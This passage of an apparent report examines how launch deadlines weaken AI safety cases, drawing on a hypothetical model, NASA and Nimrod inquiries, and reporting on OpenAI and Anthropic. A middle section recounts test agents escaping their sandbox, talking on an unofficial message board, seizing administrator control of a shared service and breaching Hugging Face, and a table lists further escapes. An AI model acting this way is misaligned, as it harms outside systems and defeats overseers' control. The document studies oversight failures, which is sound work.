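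A developer facing a deadline is also more likely to run the human trial on an earlier checkpoint, which usually makes M look safer. The error in testing the safeguards is less predictable, because later training could make M better at refusing harmful requests or undo some of what it had learned. Every saved copy of a model can have an identifier and a date, so a reviewer can compare the copy used in each test with the copy on sale.

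The most misleading shortcut may be replacing expert testers with an automated test. M's developer could write a program that sends 10,000 known harmful requests to M in an afternoon. If 50 get useful answers, the failure rate is 0.5%, with an interval of about 0.4% to 0.7%, and the residual risk falls to 0.30 × 0.005 = 0.0015. M looks ten times safer than after the expert test, and the estimate looks much more certain. But the program sends each request once, in a familiar form, while an expert spends a day changing her approach after every refusal. The narrow interval describes how well M handles the program's requests, which may have little to do with how well it handles an expert's.

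NASA engineers relied on a fast substitute of this kind during the last flight of the space shuttle Columbia. On 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the shuttle's fuel tank during launch and hit the left wing. Sixteen days later, Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth, killing all seven people on board. While the shuttle was still in orbit, a team of engineers had until 24 January to report on the damage, and estimated it with Crater, a mathematical model that gave answers quickly. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003), engineers had tested Crater on debris of up to 3 cubic inches, and the foam was about 400 times that size, at 1,200 cubic inches. Other programs could analyse large debris, but NASA and its contractor Boeing had not approved them because checking them against experiments would take time.

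The tool's speed was only part of the problem. Crater predicted damage deeper than the thickness of the tiles that protected the shuttle from heat. The engineers discounted this result because Crater had a record of overpredicting damage, but that record came from small debris. A test that overestimates damage in its usual range may not do so outside it, and a reviewer at NASA or an AI company can't catch the mistake without knowing that range. For M's automated test, the useful record would show how often the program and the experts agreed about the same safeguards.

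### Changing the rules after the results

A developer can also keep its tests the same and change what it compares the results with. M's uplift is 15 points over web search but only 2 points over the competitor's model, so switching the baseline a week before launch would bring M under the threshold. Raising the threshold from 10 points to 16 would do the same. Either change might have a good reason behind it, so the reason alone is a poor guide to whether the deadline influenced the decision. A better sign is that the developer changed the rule after seeing the result.

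The physicist Richard Feynman describes in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* how this can happen gradually. He served on the presidential commission that investigated the loss of the shuttle Challenger in 1986, and his essay is an appendix to its report. One of his examples is the turbine blades in a fuel pump of the shuttle's main engines. NASA seems to have started with a rule that two sample engines must each run without failure for twice the time it wanted to certify. American civil aviation authorities count a cracked blade as a failure.

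Then blades began to crack, the earliest after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power. In the spirit of the original rule, NASA would have limited the blades to half that time, about 690 seconds, but it set the limit at 1,375. Officials could defend this as cautious because it was well under half the 3,800 seconds that one set of blades had run without cracking. But two other sets that had run at least as long had 17 cracked blades between them. Finally, officials argued that only a blade that had broken right through should count as a failure, and by that definition no engine had ever failed.

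Feynman accepts that the last argument may have been correct, since inspectors might always catch a crack before it grew large enough to break the blade, but he objects that nobody knew this well enough to rely on it. He says the limit was set high because Challenger was due to fly with an engine that would be very close to it by the end of the flight. He concludes that when engineers can't work fast enough to meet the original standards, "the criteria are altered so that flights may still be certified in time." He could reconstruct the steps because NASA had kept its certification rules, a history of exceptions to them, and the arguments from each preflight review.

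People can get a similar result by choosing which data to count. In October 2002, after foam had come off the shuttle Atlantis's fuel tank, NASA's headquarters safety office estimated a 99% chance that none would come off the same area on the next flight. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that the office had counted only the flights since the previous known loss, which excluded three earlier losses. The office had also treated both sides of the tank alike, although only the left side had ever lost foam from this area. The board's recount, which included two losses that NASA had missed, found that foam came off there on about 10% of flights.

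Expert estimates are even easier to shift, because there may be no measurement to contradict them. Take the upper-end figure of 0.12 from M's shortened tests. Suppose that the people preparing the case reconsider all four inputs, and lower each by a fifth: the number of attempts, the uplift, the chance that a completed task leads to harm, and the share of requests that gets through. Then

0.12 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.049

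and M passes. Each change is small compared with the uncertainty in the input, so nobody need feel that they have done anything improper. A reviewer who has only the final inputs would probably accept them. With the original estimates as well, she could see that every revision went in the same direction, and ask what the experts had learned between the two.

### Closing questions in time for launch

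A safety case normally lists open questions that someone must answer before release. When time is short, people can reclassify a question instead of answering it.

The loss of foam from Atlantis is a clear example. A group of engineers recommended classifying it as an "in-flight anomaly", which would have required NASA to solve the problem, or show that it was harmless, before the next launch. Managers instead recorded it as an "action", which they had never done with a known foam loss from that part of the tank. They asked for a report by 5 December, although the next shuttle was due to launch on 10 November, and later postponed the report until after Columbia's flight. The rules did not require anyone to discuss actions when reviewing whether Columbia was ready to fly, and the review documents don't mention this one.

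The manager who chaired Columbia's mission team knew the reasoning was weak. She had attended the October meeting that approved flying again and had not objected to the rationale, but while Columbia was in orbit she wrote to a colleague that it "was lousy then and still is". When she asked about the foam that week, she mostly asked whether it would delay the following flight.

This route leaves good evidence if the developer keeps a dated list of questions. A reviewer can look for questions due after launch, several closed in the last few days before it, and any closed without new evidence. In 1992, after an earlier loss of foam, one NASA office closed its investigation two days before the next flight by declaring the damage an "accepted flight risk". For M, the equivalent would be an entry dated the afternoon before launch that reads "Filter updated after the safeguard test: low risk, closed",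 with no test attached.

The British military had a safety case of this kind for its Nimrod patrol aircraft. One of the aircraft, XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan in September 2006, killing all 14 people on board. The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave led the official inquiry. The executive summary of his report, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), states that the manufacturer, BAE Systems, had left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", with some hazards in both groups. One hazard in both groups was the risk of fire from the hot-air duct that ignited the fuel on XV230.

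An honest list of open hazards would still have been useful. But at meetings in 2004 to hand over the work, BAE Systems gave the impression that it had finished, and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards remained open. The Ministry of Defence team responsible for the Nimrod did not read the reports carefully before approving them. QinetiQ, which was supposed to give independent advice, approved the work without reading any of the reports. The ministry's team later rated the fire hazard "Tolerable". Haddon-Cave concluded that a competent safety case would have prevented the accident. BAE Systems accepted full responsibility for failings in its work and apologised in its *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230* (2009).

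The open hazards were recorded all along in reports that the people approving the work hadn't read properly. In a speech eight years after the inquiry, Haddon-Cave (2017) listed "audits of process only" among the faults of the military's safety cases. Such an audit would have found all the signatures on the Nimrod case but could have missed the open hazards.

### Asking for proof of danger

A deadline can also shift the burden of proof. Before the tests, M's developer says it will release M only if it can show that residual risk is below 0.05. After the shortened tests, it says it will release M unless someone can show that residual risk is above 0.05. The shortened tests show neither, so the developer can launch under the new rule, although the original rule would have required it to wait or test more.

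Weak tests then make it easier for the developer to launch, just as they would make it easier to avoid safeguards if there were no "cannot rule out" rule. The short trial has only about a 31% chance of detecting a 15-point uplift, so anyone who has to use it to prove an uplift of that size will usually fail.

The engineers studying Columbia's wing were in this position. They wanted photographs of the damage, which military equipment on the ground or in orbit might have been able to take. NASA employees and contractors made three requests, but managers did not obtain any pictures. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that the engineers had to prove there was a safety problem before managers would ask for images, although they needed the images to find out whether there was one. The board called this a reversal of the usual requirement to prove that a situation is safe.

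The change may be visible only in how decisions are worded and in requests that managers refused. For M, a release memo might change from "the tests show that residual risk is below 0.05" to "the tests found no evidence that residual risk is above 0.05", which is easy to mistake for the first. A reviewer would also want to know whether testers had asked for more time, who refused, and whether anyone had to justify the refusal. Feakins and colleagues criticise the argument that a model is safe because its developer found nothing wrong, and that argument gets weaker the less time the developer spends looking.

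### How much the accidents show about deadlines

The space shuttle Columbia provides the best evidence that a date can affect safety decisions. NASA had promised to launch Node 2, a section of the International Space Station, on 19 February 2004, more than a year after Columbia's last flight. The station was late and over budget, and NASA feared losing the support of Congress and the White House. To meet the date, NASA had to launch ten flights in less than 16 months. Headquarters sent managers a screensaver that counted down to the date. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board attributed the pressure to "an artificial requirement" to deliver Node 2 by a certain date.

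Several senior managers told the board there was no undue pressure, but the workforce disagreed, and the board sided with the workforce. By December 2002, the two programmes had planned work over the holidays, reduced the scope of some tests, and skipped or deferred others that they had previously called requirements. One employee thought the schedule probably affected decisions subconsciously, even though people didn't want it to. The board warned that each small concession adds a little risk, until managers no longer know how much they have accepted in total.

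The evidence that the date changed the decision about the foam is weaker. The board says only that the date "may well have subtly influenced" how managers handled the problem. They had been getting used to foam loss for two decades, long before anyone chose the Node 2 date, and each safe landing made it seem more normal. They might have made the same decision without a deadline.

Feynman reports that NASA's working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while management put it at 1 in 100,000. At management's figure, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one. By the end of Columbia's last flight, NASA had flown 113 shuttle missions and lost two shuttles, or about 1 in 57, so the engineers' estimate was much closer.

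Engineers also disagreed with each other. For a failure of the main engines alone, engineers at the company that made them estimated 1 in 10,000, NASA's engineers at the Marshall Space Flight Center estimated 1 in 300, and an independent engineer estimated 1 or 2 in 100. Feynman suggests that managers either wanted to reassure the government so it would keep funding NASA, or sincerely believed their figure because they didn't communicate with their engineers. Neither explanation requires a deadline. The gap between managers and engineers shows how far an organisation's official estimate can depart from the evidence, but the turbine blades are better evidence of how a schedule can contribute to this.

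Nimrod is the weakest of the three as evidence about time pressure. Haddon-Cave found that BAE Systems rushed its work, but his inquiry, as quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*, also found that the safety case took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000. He put much of the blame on a widespread assumption that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. More time would not have helped people who already assumed the aircraft was safe. The ministry was also under heavy pressure to save money, including a target to cut its logistics organisation's costs by 20% in five years. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) also cites Nimrod as a safety case that became mere paperwork.

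All three inquiries began with an accident, so they can't show how often organisations meet hard deadlines without harming anyone. One comparison within NASA suggests that standards don't always fall. Feynman praised the shuttle's flight software team, which supported the same launches. A separate group tested each new version as a customer looking for faults would, and he saw no sign that the team was gradually lowering its standards. Even there, managers had recently suggested cutting some of the tests to save money.

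### The case for deadlines

The Columbia board called schedules essential tools and said that aggressive ones are often a sign of a healthy organisation. M's developer also has reasons to want a deadline. Without one, its testers could always keep trying for another day, and its experts could always revise their estimates again. A deadline makes them decide which tests matter most, and makes managers settle disagreements they might otherwise leave for months.

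The benefit of further testing also diminishes. Going from 20 to 100 people in each group cuts the width of M's uplift interval from about 40 points to 18. Going from 100 to 400 cuts it only from 18 to 9, although it takes 300 more people in each group. With the safeguard test, the developer could have stopped much sooner. Had 7 of 140 attempts got through, the upper end of the interval would have been about 10%. Combined with the full trial, this gives

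0.48 × 0.10 = 0.048 added harmful events a year

which is just within the limit. Ten testers could make 140 attempts in 14 working days instead of 40. The developer would need to choose the number beforehand, because if it stopped as soon as the figure fell below 0.05, it would sometimes stop during a lucky run.

Delay also has drawbacks. Customers go without M's help with ordinary work and keep using the current model, which may have worse safeguards. The evidence also becomes outdated, as it did in the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues.

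Delaying M by eight weeks would itself prevent very little harm. If the best estimate is right, M would add only 0.015 × 8/52 ≈ 0.002 harmful events in that time. The delay would prevent much more harm if the extra tests showed that the true figure is 0.12 a year, because otherwise M might stay on sale for years. So the developer should ask whether any plausible result of the extra tests would change its decision. After the shortened tests, a result could change it, because the upper end of the estimate is more than twice the limit. After the full tests, another month might make the estimate more precise without changing the decision.

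These arguments support setting a date for a decision more strongly than promising a release on that date. If M's developer is free to decide against release on that date, it gets most of the benefits of a deadline and can still act on a bad result. It could also keep the date and offer M only to a small group of vetted customers until it finishes testing. The Columbia board recommended that NASA regularly re-examine its deadlines, so that managers would recognise any additional risk they took to meet them and judge whether it was acceptable.

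A deadline can stay in place even when managers assumed it could move. When NASA's managers approved the plan for Node 2 in 2001, the date was realistic, and they expected to get a delay if circumstances justified one. In December 2002, they showed the head of the agency a slide that gave the target launch date as 19 February 2004 and the most likely date as between 19 March and 19 April.

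## What is known about deadlines in AI releases

NASA's deadlines are well documented because accident investigators could read the agency's files. Most of what outsiders know about deadlines at AI companies comes from journalists who talked to current and former staff, and most of it concerns OpenAI. There is fairly strong evidence that launch dates have cut testing short, but much weaker evidence that they have changed an estimate of risk.

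### GPT-4o and o1

OpenAI presented its model GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's developer conference. Kahn, Goldman and Hays (2024), in *Before Mira Murati’s surprise exit from OpenAI, staff grumbled its o1 model*, report that OpenAI chose the date to draw attention away from the new AI features Google was about to announce. OpenAI disputes this and says only its own safety and readiness processes determine when it releases a model.

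GPT-4o was also OpenAI's first big chance to apply its Preparedness Framework. According to a Washington Post report reprinted in the Sun Journal, OpenAI's leaders set the launch date and invited staff to a launch party before testing had begun. The testers then had to finish their evaluations in one week. A source told Kahn and colleagues that the testing took nine days and that people worked more than 20 hours a day to finish.

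A member of OpenAI's preparedness team, which ran the tests, told the Post that a week had been enough but that the timing was "squeezed" and the team was rethinking how it worked. A company spokesperson said that OpenAI had not cut corners, had held back some of the model's multimedia features for further safety work, and would allow more time in future. The company and its critics roughly agree on how long the testing took but disagree about whether it was long enough.

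The preparedness team had expected the problem. In April it agreed on a fallback plan with company leaders, including Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. If the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. The team also rehearsed the tests, booked human evaluators in several cities, and warned the Safety Advisory Group that it would have little time to study the results.

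The fallback plan was sensible because it let OpenAI act on a bad result without cancelling the event. But it could only help with problems that the testers found before the launch. When safety teams asked Murati for more time, she told them the date could not change.

OpenAI launched GPT-4o before the testers had finished or fully checked their work. They had preliminarily judged the model safe to release, and OpenAI rated its risk "medium". According to one of Kahn and colleagues' sources, a safety researcher later found that GPT-4o seemed to exceed OpenAI's limit for persuasion, a model's ability to change people's views or get them to do something. The researcher told colleagues that the right rating might be "high", and OpenAI had promised not to release models with that rating.

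OpenAI replied that the higher ratings came from a flaw in the later tests. It also said it was confident in its original assessment because hundreds of millions of people had used GPT-4o safely. This record of use is weak evidence about persuasion in particular, because people who come to believe something false through a chatbot may never realize it, and so never report it.

If model M's developer had measured an uplift of 8 points before launch and 15 points in a second trial a month later, an outsider who knew only those two figures couldn't tell which trial was wrong. Outsiders know even less about GPT-4o. Nobody in either the researcher's account or OpenAI's lowered a rating to meet the date. If the researcher was right, the short schedule let OpenAI release the model before anyone had found the problem, and if OpenAI was right, the first rating was correct despite the rush.

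Kahn and colleagues describe a similar dispute over o1, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in preview on 12 September 2024. Their source said that Sam Altman, the chief executive, wanted to release o1 almost as soon as OpenAI had trained it, largely to impress potential investors. OpenAI was then trying to raise as much as $7 billion. Many of Murati's teams thought o1 wasn't ready, but they lost the argument.

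Some of their objections were about safety and others were about the model's inconsistent performance, so the dispute is only partly evidence about safety. The work done after the launch is more relevant to a safety case. The team that makes models more helpful and safer normally finishes before release, but it was still working on o1 almost three weeks after the launch. OpenAI responded with a statement from two members of its board's safety committee, who said the release had shown rigorous evaluations and safeguards at every step.

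Most of these sources spoke anonymously, but the Post also quoted two former employees by name. William Saunders, a research engineer who resigned three months before the GPT-4o launch, described "rushed and not very solid" safety work done to meet a shipping date. His comment suggests that the hurry began before GPT-4o. Jan Leike, who had led one of OpenAI's safety teams, resigned days after the launch and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products." In the remarks the Post quoted, neither man claimed that OpenAI had changed a risk rating.

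### Months of testing become days

On 11 April 2025, the Financial Times' *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* reported that OpenAI had shortened safety testing across several models. GPT-4 had gone through six months of testing, while some people testing newer models had less than a week, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. The Financial Times' sources thought that OpenAI was hurrying to keep up with Google, Meta and xAI. Windows Central quoted one person who had worked on testing o3, then unreleased, as telling the newspaper that safety testing had been more thorough when the technology was less important.

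The comparison with GPT-4 exaggerates the decline in testing in one respect, because a week of automated tests can include more attempts than a month of manual ones, though not attempts as persistent as an expert's. OpenAI said automating tests had made it more efficient, and Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. The decline may also have started earlier than the headline suggested. OpenAI had already tested GPT-4o in about a week in 2024, so the contrast with GPT-4 doesn't show that testing times fell between 2024 and 2025.

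The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* describes two specific complaints. The first is about fine-tuning, or giving a model extra training, here to see how much it could help with something like a biological weapon. OpenAI had committed to such specialised tests, but had reportedly run them only on older and less capable models. Its safety report on o3-mini mentioned a biological task that GPT-4o could solve after fine-tuning, but gave no such result for o3-mini or other newer models. Readers therefore couldn't tell how capable a fine-tuned o3-mini would be.

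The second complaint is that OpenAI tested checkpoints instead of the versions it released. A former technical employee called this bad practice. OpenAI said the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models.

A deadline may not be the main reason for either practice. Fine-tuning tests require special datasets and outside experts, so a company might skip them to save money even when it has enough time. OpenAI pointed out that no common standard requires them, and said it follows best practices and documents its methods openly.

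METR, one of OpenAI's outside testers, said on the record that it had evaluated o3 in "a relatively short time" and had used only simple tools to help the model act as an agent. It expected more effort to bring out higher scores, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test the company's*. This is good evidence that METR's result was a lower bound, but not that testing times were getting shorter. A correction to the story, which appears in All Global News' *OpenAI Partner Limited Testing Time for O3 AI Model*, explains that METR had not meant that it had less time for o3 than for o1.

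### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI was running cybersecurity tests on some of its models, which were working as agents that could carry out long computer tasks by themselves. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards so that the tests would show the models' full ability. The models got out of their closed environment, reached the internet, and broke into Hugging Face's systems.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had missed several warning signs or failed to act on them. OpenAI itself lists them in its *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*:

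- By 26 May, agents had reached the internet without permission during training. Around the same time, an internal team noticed some of this access and saw an agent using an unofficial message board.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to a cybersecurity test in which agents were using a shared software service to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network. The staff on call advised that OpenAI didn't need to stop the test.
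- On 4 July, the agents' activity made the service unavailable. Staff investigated the next day and found that agents had gained administrator-level control of it. They took it offline and blocked the routes that they knew about.
- On 7 July, OpenAI resumed the tests. Agents were on the public internet again the next day.

The agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July and connected it with the breach on 20 July, 55 days after agents first reached the internet through the shared service. In its report, OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have led to an earlier response. It also says that in early July the leaders responsible for handling incidents did not know about the message board or understand why it mattered.

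The reason for the slow response is unclear from this record. OpenAI restarted the tests two days after finding that agents had taken control of the service. Staff may have been in a hurry, or may have believed they had fixed the problem. Most of the activity came from a research prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release, so that model had no launch date. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also took part.

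Pressure to release products could still have contributed indirectly. A team busy with launches has less time to secure the shared systems that every model runs on, including the prototypes. Wired reported in August 2026 that OpenAI staff blamed pressure to ship for the conditions behind the breach. Their explanation is plausible, but it is a judgement, and inexperience with agents of this kind could also have produced the same conditions.

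The most direct evidence came a month later. In The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), two OpenAI employees said they had emailed senior executives months before the breach because they worried that nobody was adequately monitoring the newest models during tests. They said the executives replied that testing had to go as fast as possible so OpenAI could release the models on time, and that the company added no new security measures. The New York Times saw messages in which the employees raised their concerns, but its article doesn't make clear whether it also saw the executives' reply.

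An OpenAI spokesperson said the company took all security concerns seriously and had internal channels for reporting them. He also said it recognised a need to move faster on security and had slowed some AI development. His quoted answer doesn't address the alleged remark about release dates. The newspaper disclosed that it is suing OpenAI over copyright. That is a conflict of interest, but it doesn't make the employees' messages less real.

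If the employees' account is accurate, managers gave a release date as their reason for not slowing the tests down. That is stronger evidence of a deadline's influence than anything in the earlier reports. But the employees were asking for better monitoring, and their warning was not about an estimate of a model's danger. Better monitoring also might not have prevented the breach. OpenAI's tools raised alerts on 27 June and 5 July, and after the first alert the staff on call decided that the test could continue.

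David Robinson, who worked on safety transparency at OpenAI for more than three years, has since criticised its safety culture in The Atlantic. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* reports his view that OpenAI fixes problems only after they appear, and that changing this from inside was nearly impossible because everything moved so fast. His complaint is about the company's general pace rather than the date of any one release.

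After the breach, Fortune (2026) asked OpenAI whether the models involved had met its "Critical" standard for cybersecurity, and OpenAI did not answer directly. One expert pointed out that the standard was hard to apply because it refers to unknown flaws "of all severity levels" and outsiders did not know how severe these flaws were. Vague wording makes it easier for a company to choose the rating that suits its schedule. There is no public evidence that OpenAI did so here, and it gave GPT-6 Astra the Critical rating less than six weeks later.

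### When companies waited

AI companies have also delayed releases and stopped training. A delay prompted by a test result suggests that the company will act on evidence before anything goes wrong. A delay that follows an incident or public criticism is less reassuring, because the company might have gone ahead if nobody had noticed the problem.

| Decision in 2026 | What happened first | Likely cause |
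|---|---|---|
| OpenAI slows the release of GPT-6 Astra, August | Early results could not rule out the Critical level in cybersecurity | Test evidence, soon after an incident |
| OpenAI pauses some training for two weeks, August | Its agents had broken into Hugging Face | Incident |
| Anthropic pauses its riskier training environments for several weeks, August | Its models had escaped tests and attacked outside systems | Incident |
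| OpenAI pauses training of its most advanced models, September | A model got past new safeguards and reached the internet | Incident |
| OpenAI withholds GPT-6.1 Astra, September | Its researchers raised security concerns | Internal evidence, under outside pressure |

Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that OpenAI had slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra because of its doubts about the Critical level. The release began 27 days after OpenAI announced those doubts, so the delay was at most 27 days if the original launch date had not already passed when OpenAI made the announcement. OpenAI changed its plans because of an uncertain result, before the model had reached any customers.

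While deciding about Astra, OpenAI was also rewriting its Preparedness Framework, most of which dated from 2023. A company that changes its rules while a model is close to a threshold can easily make the rules fit the model, but OpenAI still rated Astra Critical.

OpenAI paused training twice, both times after something had gone wrong. The August pause covered reinforcement learning for models it meant to deploy, and the company kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. In September, OpenAI disclosed that a model had broken through new safeguards, and then found earlier cases of unauthorised internet access that it had missed. The pauses show that OpenAI was willing to give up training time, but not that it would have done so in response to its employees' warnings. According to the two employees, the company had received those warnings months before the breach.

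GPT-6.1 Astra is the best evidence that a developer can abandon a planned release date. OpenAI planned to release the model in October, but announced on 28 September that it would not, because of concerns its own researchers had raised. In 2024, its safety staff asked for more time with GPT-4o and did not get it. OpenAI may have become more cautious since then, or the concerns about Astra may have been more serious.

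But by September 2026 the company was also under outside pressure. Its agents' behaviour had set off an international debate, and it had just paused training. Internal evidence and outside pressure were both reasons to hold the model back, so we can't tell from the decision which mattered more. A better test would be a case where a company delayed a model while it faced no outside pressure and nobody outside knew of any problem.

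Kahn and colleagues report that, before GPT-4o, Murati had sometimes delayed launches because safety teams needed more time, even when commercial teams objected. The account is anonymous and gives no dates or model names, but it suggests that launch dates at OpenAI were sometimes flexible long before the breach. Outsiders are also less likely to hear about delays like these, because a company has little reason to announce a delay when it never published the original date.

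Anthropic said in mid-August that a pause on its most capable models would be unnecessary if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report, according to Axios. On 31 August, it announced a pause in its riskier training environments. Reports in late November described another delay at Anthropic, of six weeks. This delay would be good evidence that deadlines can move in response to testing if a test result prompted it, but weaker evidence if an incident did.

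### Changes in what companies promise

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place. It now commits to delaying only under certain conditions, mainly when it has a clear lead over its competitors. It argued mainly that if a careful company paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace.

That is a serious reason, but the old pledge was useful inside Anthropic. An employee who thought the safeguards were inadequate could point to a rule that put safety ahead of the launch date. Under the new policy, the same employee may also have to argue about how far ahead the company is, and competitors' progress is hard to judge from outside.

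Six months after dropping the pledge, Anthropic paused work involving certain training environments, though it didn't pause the development of its models as a whole. This shows that a company may stop some work without a written promise, but not that it would stop in the situation for which Anthropic wrote the pledge.

OpenAI also broke up its preparedness team and moved the work on biology and cybersecurity into the teams that build its systems, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*. The news came out in August 2026, while the company was still dealing with the breach.

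The Next Web also gives the case for the change. A central risk team can end up collecting warnings that nobody acts on, and specialists who work beside the engineers may notice problems sooner. Many security organisations have made the same move and considered it an improvement. The breach gives this argument some support, since a team inside OpenAI saw the agents' behaviour in May but the leaders responsible for incidents didn't understand it in early July.

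Deadlines are the strongest argument against having safety specialists report to the manager in charge of a launch. Before the GPT-4o launch, the preparedness team negotiated a fallback plan with company leaders. A specialist who reports to the launch manager may find it harder to ask for such a plan. How much harder depends on whether specialists can take their concerns to someone who isn't responsible for the release date.

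OpenAI and Anthropic have both argued that the whole industry should slow down together. In late November 2026 they proposed common limits, partly because a company that is cautious on its own may lose business to one that isn't. The idea had been gaining support since the summer. When OpenAI slowed down in August, Nick Moës of The Future Society, an AI governance nonprofit, warned that it risked being "replaced by Anthropic" if its rivals carried on. eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* relayed his comment and reported that more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google had signed a letter asking governments and companies to pace frontier AI development jointly.

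In September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules. At the same time, OpenAI published an account of how AI was speeding up its research (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also proposed slowing down, and Altman agreed with him. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, called Amodei's concerns a "distraction" and said that if the experiments had become unsafe, the labs should shut down. Nvidia supplies most of the chips for training frontier models, so a slowdown could reduce its sales.

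Companies that make these proposals for joint action in effect admit that competition affects their timing, and the accounts of GPT-4o and o3 support this. The companies also benefit from arguing that only joint action can work, because then no single company has to explain why it didn't slow down earlier. But the delays of August and September 2026 show that OpenAI and Anthropic could each stop some work without waiting for an agreement.

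Common limits would also remove only some of the pressure. They could have made it less important for OpenAI to present GPT-4o before Google's conference, but would have done less to relieve the pressure to hurry o1 if Altman's main reason was to impress investors.

### How strong the evidence is

The evidence of shortened testing is strongest for GPT-4o. The Post spoke to several people, as did Kahn and colleagues, and a member of the team that ran the tests confirmed that the testing took a week. For o3, the claim that testers had only days comes from anonymous sources, although METR's statement about its own work is consistent with it. The New York Times report is also evidence that managers prioritized a release date over a request for better monitoring.

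Only the dispute over GPT-4o's persuasion rating comes close to showing that a deadline made a risk estimate wrong. But OpenAI rejects the later result, and the source describes a problem that testers missed rather than a rating that somebody changed. None of these reports describes an expert lowering an estimate, or a committee choosing an easier baseline, because a launch was near.

It is hard to say how much that absence means. Staff notice when they work through the night, and they can tell a journalist about it without understanding the details of a risk assessment. Far fewer people see an estimate change between two drafts, and they may not recognise the deadline's influence on their own judgement. But several former OpenAI employees have criticised the company in public, and if one of them had known of a clear case of an altered estimate, it would probably have come out, because it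 would have been their best argument. So there are likely few blatant cases, but small adjustments could be common without anyone outside knowing.

The reports also can't show how common the problem is. They cover a few launches, and journalists have more reason to write about a chaotic launch than an orderly one. They also focus on OpenAI, which has many critics among its former staff. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, told The New York Times that other AI companies were not much better, but he was talking about security and training practices. The lack of similar reports about deadlines at other companies doesn't show that those companies test their models for longer.

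A reviewer of M's safety case who learned that the developer had rushed the tests would therefore have reason to trust the estimate less, but not to multiply it by a standard correction, because nothing in the public record shows how large that correction should be. The reviewer could judge M by the upper end of its estimated risk, which after the shortened tests is 0.12 harmful events per year, and ask whether anyone had changed the inputs as the launch approached.

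## Fixing the test plan in advance and recording every change

A reviewer can tell whether M's developer changed its inputs as the launch approached only if the developer wrote down the original ones. The most useful record is therefore a test plan that the developer dates and signs before it has any results. Researchers who run trials with volunteers already do this, as Hong and colleagues did when they registered their main measure.

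### Before testing

M's developer signs this illustrative plan on 1 March 2026:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Baseline | Web search with AI-written answers switched off, and no AI model |
| Main measure | Share of untrained adults who complete the harder task within two weeks |
| Trial size | 100 people with M and 100 without |
| Elicitation | Specialists keep improving prompts and tools until two weeks in a row each add less than 3 points to M's practice score |
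| Safeguard test | 400 attempts of one day each, by ten outside testers, with all safeguards on |
| Capability threshold | 10 points of uplift. M counts as over it unless the whole 95% interval is below it |
| Acceptance criterion | After safeguards, less than 5 points of uplift and less than 0.05 added harmful events a year, using the upper ends of both 95% intervals |
| Model | The finished version. If the developer starts the trial with an earlier checkpoint and the finished M scores over 3 points higher on the practice test, it repeats the trial |

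Without such a plan, the developer could make these choices after seeing the results. Suppose it ran trials on three equally suitable tasks, and M's true uplift was 15 points on each. Chance would make the three results differ, and the lowest would be about 11 points on average. The developer could report only that result, making M look safer without writing anything false. Naming one main measure in advance prevents this.

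The developer should also calculate what its trial could show if M were harmless. If M's true uplift were only 3 points, a trial with 100 people in each group would produce an interval entirely below 10 points only about half the time, and a trial with 200 in each group would do so about four times in five. Since M counts as over the threshold unless the developer can rule that out, the developer may decide in March that a larger trial is worth paying for, while there is still time, as there would not be in June.

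The details of a biological test could help an attacker or end up in a later model's training data, so a developer may not want to publish its test plan. It can instead publish a cryptographic hash of the plan, a short code calculated from the file that changes if even one character of the file changes. When a reviewer later sees the plan, she can recalculate the hash and confirm that nobody has edited the plan since the developer published the hash.

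Companies' published policies are much less specific than M's plan. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve of them against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other industries. Scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and thresholds often depended on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable definition. The researchers work at SaferAI and based the criteria on their own group's framework, so another group might have scored the policies differently. They also scored only published policies. A company may have a detailed private plan, but outsiders couldn't tell if it loosened the limits in that plan.

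### During testing

Once testing begins, the developer keeps a hazard log, a running list of the ways M could lead to harm, what the developer has done about each one, and who is responsible for it. One entry might read: "A trained biologist uses M for one difficult step. Open. The trial covers only novices." That entry would stop the developer from treating a good trial result as evidence about trained biologists. The developer should also add hazards that nobody had thought of in March. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for such risks, because their policies concentrate on fixed categories.

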